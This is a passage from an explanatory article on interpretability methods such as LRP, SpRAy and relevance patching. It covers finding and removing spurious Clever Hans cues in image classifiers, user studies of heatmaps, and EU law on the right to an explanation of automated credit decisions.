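| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 69.6% | 37.8% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 30.9% | 16.0% | 66.5% | 90.0% |
| Grey squares, ResNet-18 | 93.4% | 9.3% | 100.0% | 31.9% |
| Tissue patches, ResNet-18 | 22.0% | 16.3% | 53.0% | 93.0% |

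SCE's explanations led to the largest improvement in every row. For the tissue patches, however, SCE often failed to produce an explanation, and its improvement was only slightly larger than the best rival's. The simulated user never misreads a picture, so a real engineer would probably gain less.

SCE depends on all its parts working together. Without the smoother imitation, it changed the prediction in only 2% of cases on the grey squares. Bender and colleagues say that attribution methods don't typically face such optimisation problems, and suggest combining attribution with counterfactuals. LRP could provide a simple local approximation of the network to guide the search for a counterfactual, which could then serve as the reference point for a more precise attribution. For the loan applicant, that would mean a comparison with a nearby approved application instead of a hidden root point.

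### What the law asks for

European law gives people some right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to explanation. It mentioned one only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. Article 15, which is binding, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

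The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The assessment company told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it provided also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

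The Court held that Article 15 gives people who are significantly affected by a solely automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the process worked and what it concluded. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Zhang and colleagues had similarly objected to showing people the sequence of operations behind a decision.

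An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended disclosing much more, including the formula, the values the company assigned to the woman, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. Someone with mathematical training could use these to calculate their own corrections, but most people could not. Companies may also regard the formula as a trade secret. MLex reports in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) that a company making this claim must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

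According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A counterfactual is concise and needs no formula, so it could contribute to such an explanation, but it would not always be enough for a challenge. For example, "With savings of 0.3, you would have got the loan" is true of our applicant, but it doesn't reveal that the network counted the third account against them, which they may want to dispute.

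In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender that wants to help applicants get approved next time would also have to tell them what to change, and check that they can change it.

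## What have people managed to do with prototypes and relevance scores?

The best-known successes of relevance scores have helped engineers, who can change the training data or the network itself. Researchers have used heatmaps to discover that a network relied on an irrelevant feature that accompanied a class in the training data. They call this a spurious cue, or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

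### A source tag in photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers, a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision (a standard score for such tasks) of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

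In LRP heatmaps, the deep network's relevance was on the horse and rider, but much of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on a small tag in the lower left corner naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The test photographs had the tags too, so the benchmark score could not reveal the problem.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The evidence of the fault comes from these edits, and the heatmap was useful because it suggested which ones to try.

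Adding the tag changes a prediction from "car" to "horse", so here relevance scores did lead to the kind of change that Zhang and colleagues said they don't provide. But the tag was found through heatmaps of horses, because a heatmap of the car could not have highlighted a tag that wasn't there. The refused loan applicant is in the same position as the car, because savings have a relevance score of zero in their own explanation. An engineer can compare the explanations of many inputs, but an applicant usually sees only one.

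The heatmaps also showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water around them. Given a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network did better partly because it had already trained on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied. An engineer might therefore repair the classifier by using more varied data as well as cutting out the tags.

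### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Nobody can look carefully at a heatmap for every image in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups. It first shrinks each heatmap, for example to 20 × 20 values, and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. It then computes the eigenvalues of the matrix

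L = D − W

where W records which heatmaps have links between them and D records how many links each one has. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst instead looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. One showed horses and riders, one showed hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, and two showed source tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The photographs themselves did not separate into these groups, so grouping them without the heatmaps would probably have missed the tags.

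Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tags by then, so a fault they found in their own deep network is a better test of the method. They had padded the photographs to make them square by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. After SpRAy separated out the aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding, they changed the padding method, which strongly affected the network's output.

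In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended the method to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ranked the classes by how clearly their heatmaps separated into groups, then checked 103 classes by hand. Among the 20 highest-ranked classes, a high score was a good sign of a spurious cue. Among the 20 lowest-ranked classes and 63 random ones, the ranking predicted spurious cues little better than chance. A few of the lowest-ranked classes had spurious cues too, so a low score doesn't rule them out.

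The cues they found include a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, a grey border around mountain bikes, and the heads of mannequins wearing stoles. Someone still has to decide which groups show a fault. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third showed the cue, men's upper bodies. The calculation can't determine whether a torso is a legitimate sign of swimming trunks.

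### From finding a cue to removing it

Anders and colleagues tested a repair on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they trained a network on data in which 20% of the images of that digit had a distinctive colour. All ten networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with the same mixture. When every test image had the colour, some networks did only slightly worse, but the accuracy of others fell as low as 10% because they assigned every digit to the class that had been coloured in training.

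The researchers repaired the networks by continuing training with the colour added to 20% of the images in every class, so that it no longer indicated any one digit. Afterwards, all the networks scored close to 99% even when every test image had the colour. The repair clearly worked, but it was easy because the researchers had added the colour themselves and could reproduce it exactly.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. Anders and colleagues compared the repaired networks with networks given the same amount of extra training on unchanged images. When they added a jigsaw pattern to every test image, the comparison network's accuracy fell sharply, while the repaired network's recovered to about 50%. For the watermark on garbage trucks, the repair made almost no difference. The method generally worked better when they added the cue to the network's hidden activity instead of the pixels.

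Their other repair needs no further training of the network. An engineer collects images with and without the cue and trains a linear classifier to tell their hidden activity apart. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, that represents the cue. The repaired network then replaces the activity a of each image with

(I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where z is the average activity for images without the cue. Every image ends up at the same position along v and stays where it was in all other directions.

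In the loan network, such a repair could get the refused applicant the loan without any change to their application. Suppose the bank decides that the penalty for a third account is a mistake. If an engineer holds the hidden unit h2 at 0, its value for people with two accounts, the applicant's approval score rises from 1 to 3 and they get the loan. An explanation that helps the engineer may be more useful to a wrongly refused applicant than advice about debt.

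Anders and colleagues applied this second repair to a network that classifies photographs of skin with 82.15% accuracy. In the training data, coloured plasters appeared only next to one kind of harmless mole, so the network might label a cancer next to a plaster as harmless. To test the repair, they added the direction for plasters to the network's hidden activity for every image. At one layer, this lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the repair raised it back to 0.96.

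This test is partly circular, because the repair removes the same direction that the test adds. Heatmaps suggest that the direction at that layer did not represent plasters very precisely, and the repair sometimes made the mole less relevant. At a later layer, the repair reduced the plasters' relevance and increased the mole's. Anders and colleagues give no accuracy for the repaired network, so it isn't clear how much a patient with a plaster would benefit.

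Another network labelled faces as male or female with an accuracy of 94.02%, and partly relied on shirt collars as a sign of men. The repair at the later layer had these effects:

| | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.4% of those the network got wrong | 0.4% of those it got right |
| Women | 3.1% of those the network got wrong | 0.9% of those it got right |

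Overall accuracy fell because the network had classified far more people correctly than incorrectly. If it started with 94% accuracy for women, for example, the repair would correct about 2 women in 1,000 and misclassify about 8 others.

A lower score on the test photographs doesn't necessarily mean the repair failed. The cue is common in those photographs too, so a network that stops using it loses a shortcut that worked. But the repair also made uncovered ears less relevant and in one case treated a pearl necklace as a collar, so some of the loss may come from removing features the network should have kept. Besides finding the cue, the engineers needed good examples of it and a test that did not contain the same shortcut.

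### Cues that are missing from the images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether an engineer would find a cue without knowing what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They also trained networks without these cues. They scored how similar heatmaps looked, with 0.2 to 0.4 meaning weakly similar, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar, and above 0.75 very similar.

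The results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays were as follows. The ideal heatmap here highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the image, network uses it: similarity to the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag in the image, network doesn't use it: similarity to the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: similarity between the two networks' heatmaps | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

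The first row shows that heatmaps highlight a visible tag that the network uses. The second row is more worrying, because it shows that heatmaps also highlight the tag to some extent when the network ignores it. An engineer could therefore spend weeks removing a cue that had no effect. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The last row covers an engineer who happens to look only at images without the tag. Guided backpropagation produces very similar heatmaps for the faulty and sound networks, while the other two methods produce heatmaps that differ a good deal. That difference seems more promising than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods don't reveal unknown cues, but an engineer normally has only one of the two networks, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

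These results are compatible with the discovery of the source tags. Nobody suspected those tags either, but they were present in the images that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined. Looking at images that contain a cue therefore matters more than suspecting the cue beforehand. SpRAy helps with this because it can cover a whole dataset. Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor the grouping of heatmaps, so their results don't show that SpRAy fails.

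Grouping heatmaps can also miss a cue, though. In Anders and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, one network often mistook coloured digits for an 8, the digit that had been coloured in its training data, but its heatmaps did not separate into clear groups. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes a general verdict against these methods, arguing that some types of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types on this task.

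Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the predictions of a network that identifies dog breeds, usually with an explanation, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using the network. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

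| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a class depends on something the user names in advance, such as stripes. Only people who had these scores and a warning rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know about the cue.

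The heatmaps still seem to have had some effect. Among people who were given no warning, those who saw no explanation gave both networks a 4, while those who saw heatmaps gave the sound network a 4 and the faulty one a 3. That difference may be enough to make a careful engineer investigate further, but a rating in the middle of the scale would not keep a faulty network out of use.

### Whether heatmaps help people work with a network

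An observer can't repair the network but has to decide when to trust it and predict what it will do next. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people classify images together with a network. People classified ordinary ImageNet photographs and did the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, with some images altered to fool the network. Overall, heatmaps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. For dog breeds, people who used heatmaps with the network did worse than the network alone.

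Part of the loss on dog breeds may have come from letting people overrule the network rather than from the heatmaps, since most people know less about dog breeds than a trained network does. The comparison with similar training images is more informative. In the studies of synthetic prototypes described earlier, real photographs also helped people more than generated images did. Anyone who proposes either kind of explanation should therefore show that it is more useful than a few well-chosen examples, which are easier to produce and understand.

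Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic measures of heatmap quality were poorly correlated with how well people and the network performed together. Pixel-flipping is a measure of this kind. A heatmap can correctly identify the pixels that support a class score without helping anyone decide whether the class is right.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran larger experiments, with 1,150 participants and three realistic situations. A given attribution method helped people understand the system much more in some situations than in others, so a general claim that heatmaps do or don't help people is hard to defend. Colin and colleagues conclude that refining the existing methods is not enough and that people also need other kinds of information.

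Heatmaps do seem to help prediction in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of a network that had learned to play Atari Pinball better than people do. The heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, which players normally use to hit the ball. Instead, the network nudged the virtual table to keep the ball passing back and forth over a switch that scored points. An observer who knows this can predict that the network would do badly if an update to the game punished nudging.

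Lapuschkin and colleagues say that it would take much longer to discover such things by watching the game without heatmaps. This is plausible, but they did not compare people who saw the heatmaps with people who saw only the game. The two user studies above are a reason to make that comparison.

### Scoring features inside the network

Later methods combine prototypes with relevance scores. Concept relevance propagation extends LRP to features inside the network and shows example inputs for each feature, so that a person can work out what the feature represents. The scores explain a single prediction, and the examples serve as prototypes for the internal features.

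For the refused applicant, the basic rule gives the hidden unit h1 a relevance of +3 for approval and h2 a relevance of −2. The applicant can't interpret these numbers on their own, but the bank can also show the past applicants with the highest values of h2, who will all have many accounts. The examples for h1 may include people with large savings as well as people with many accounts.

The applicant could now guess that fewer accounts or more savings might help. This is better than the input scores, which gave savings zero, but it still doesn't provide the amounts. Closing the third account would raise the approval score by only 1, rather than the 2 one might expect from the −2 for h2, because closing it also lowers h1 by 1.

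The examples can also mislead. If most people with many accounts at this bank also have large savings, someone looking at the examples for h2 might think that it penalises savings. The engineer could test this by changing only the savings in one application, but the applicant would have to rely on the bank to do so.

A method that Dreyer and colleagues published in 2024 also compares a prediction with typical strategies for its class. Suppose that most approved applicants have at most two accounts, so h2 has no relevance for them. Our applicant's −2 stands out against this pattern. The comparison helps an observer notice unusual cases, and the applicant can learn something from it about how they differ from people who got the loan. But the most unusual feature may not be the easiest to change, and here a small increase in savings would be enough for approval.

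### Locating components in language models

Researchers also use relevance scores to find the parts of a language model that produce a certain behaviour. A more direct way to find these parts is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. This shows the effect of an actual intervention, but every component needs its own run, and a large model has many components.

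Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Here a is the component's activity in the current run, a′ is its activity in the other run, and f is the output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. This method, called relevance patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

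Treating the number of accounts in the loan network as the component shows why this might help. Under the α1β0 rule, the applicant's three accounts have a relevance of +1 for approval, which gives a coefficient of 1/3.

| Accounts change from 3 to | Actual change in approval score | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −1 | +3 | −1 |

The gradient is right for the small change and badly wrong for the large one, while α1β0 is the other way round, so someone has to check both methods' estimates against actual patching.

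Rezaei Jafari did this for several models and tasks. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, contains MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. For the outputs of these blocks, the correlation with the actual effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimates and 0.956 for the estimates from relevance patching.

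This is the paper's most striking example, and the same improvement can't be expected everywhere. It is still stronger evidence than a convincing heatmap, because the scores are compared with what happens when someone changes the network. Relevance patching also did about as well as Integrated Gradients at finding small groups of features that together produce a behaviour, and it used less computation.

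Relevance patching gives researchers a shortlist of components to test. They still need a suitable pair of inputs, and should confirm the most important components by patching them. To change the model's behaviour, they would then have to edit or retrain those components and check that nothing else got worse.

### Whether to judge explanations by the actions they lead to

Orgad and colleagues describe growing concern that much interpretability research has had little practical effect. They argue that the field mainly needs a better standard for evaluating this research, more than new methods. Their standard has two parts, concreteness and validation. Roughly, a finding should point to a specific decision, and someone should check that the decision has the intended result.

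The source tag finding pointed to a particular part of particular images, and the edited photographs confirmed that this part mattered. The repair of the skin classifier was also concrete, but the evidence that it worked on real cases is weaker. Relevance patching's estimates are well validated, but finding the right components remains a result within interpretability research until someone uses it to correct a model.

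The second part of the standard is important. A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag the network ignores would lead researchers to remove the tag, which is a concrete action but wouldn't improve the network. If researchers counted only how often explanations lead to action, misleading explanations could score as well as correct ones.

One could object that this standard undervalues research whose use becomes clear only later. Orgad and colleagues say they don't want to downplay exploratory work, and Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of the game Breakout is a good example of such work. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers trained six networks, saved 200 versions of each as it learned, and computed heatmaps of the same recorded game for every version.

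Relevance increased first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the gaps at the sides of the wall, through which the ball can get behind the bricks and score many points. Sensitivity analysis never highlighted these gaps. A smaller network, with only one fully connected layer, learned to follow the ball but returned it only about three times in four, and the gaps never became relevant to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that such an analysis could help an engineer tell whether a network fails because its early layers don't recognise the objects or because its later layers don't make good use of them.
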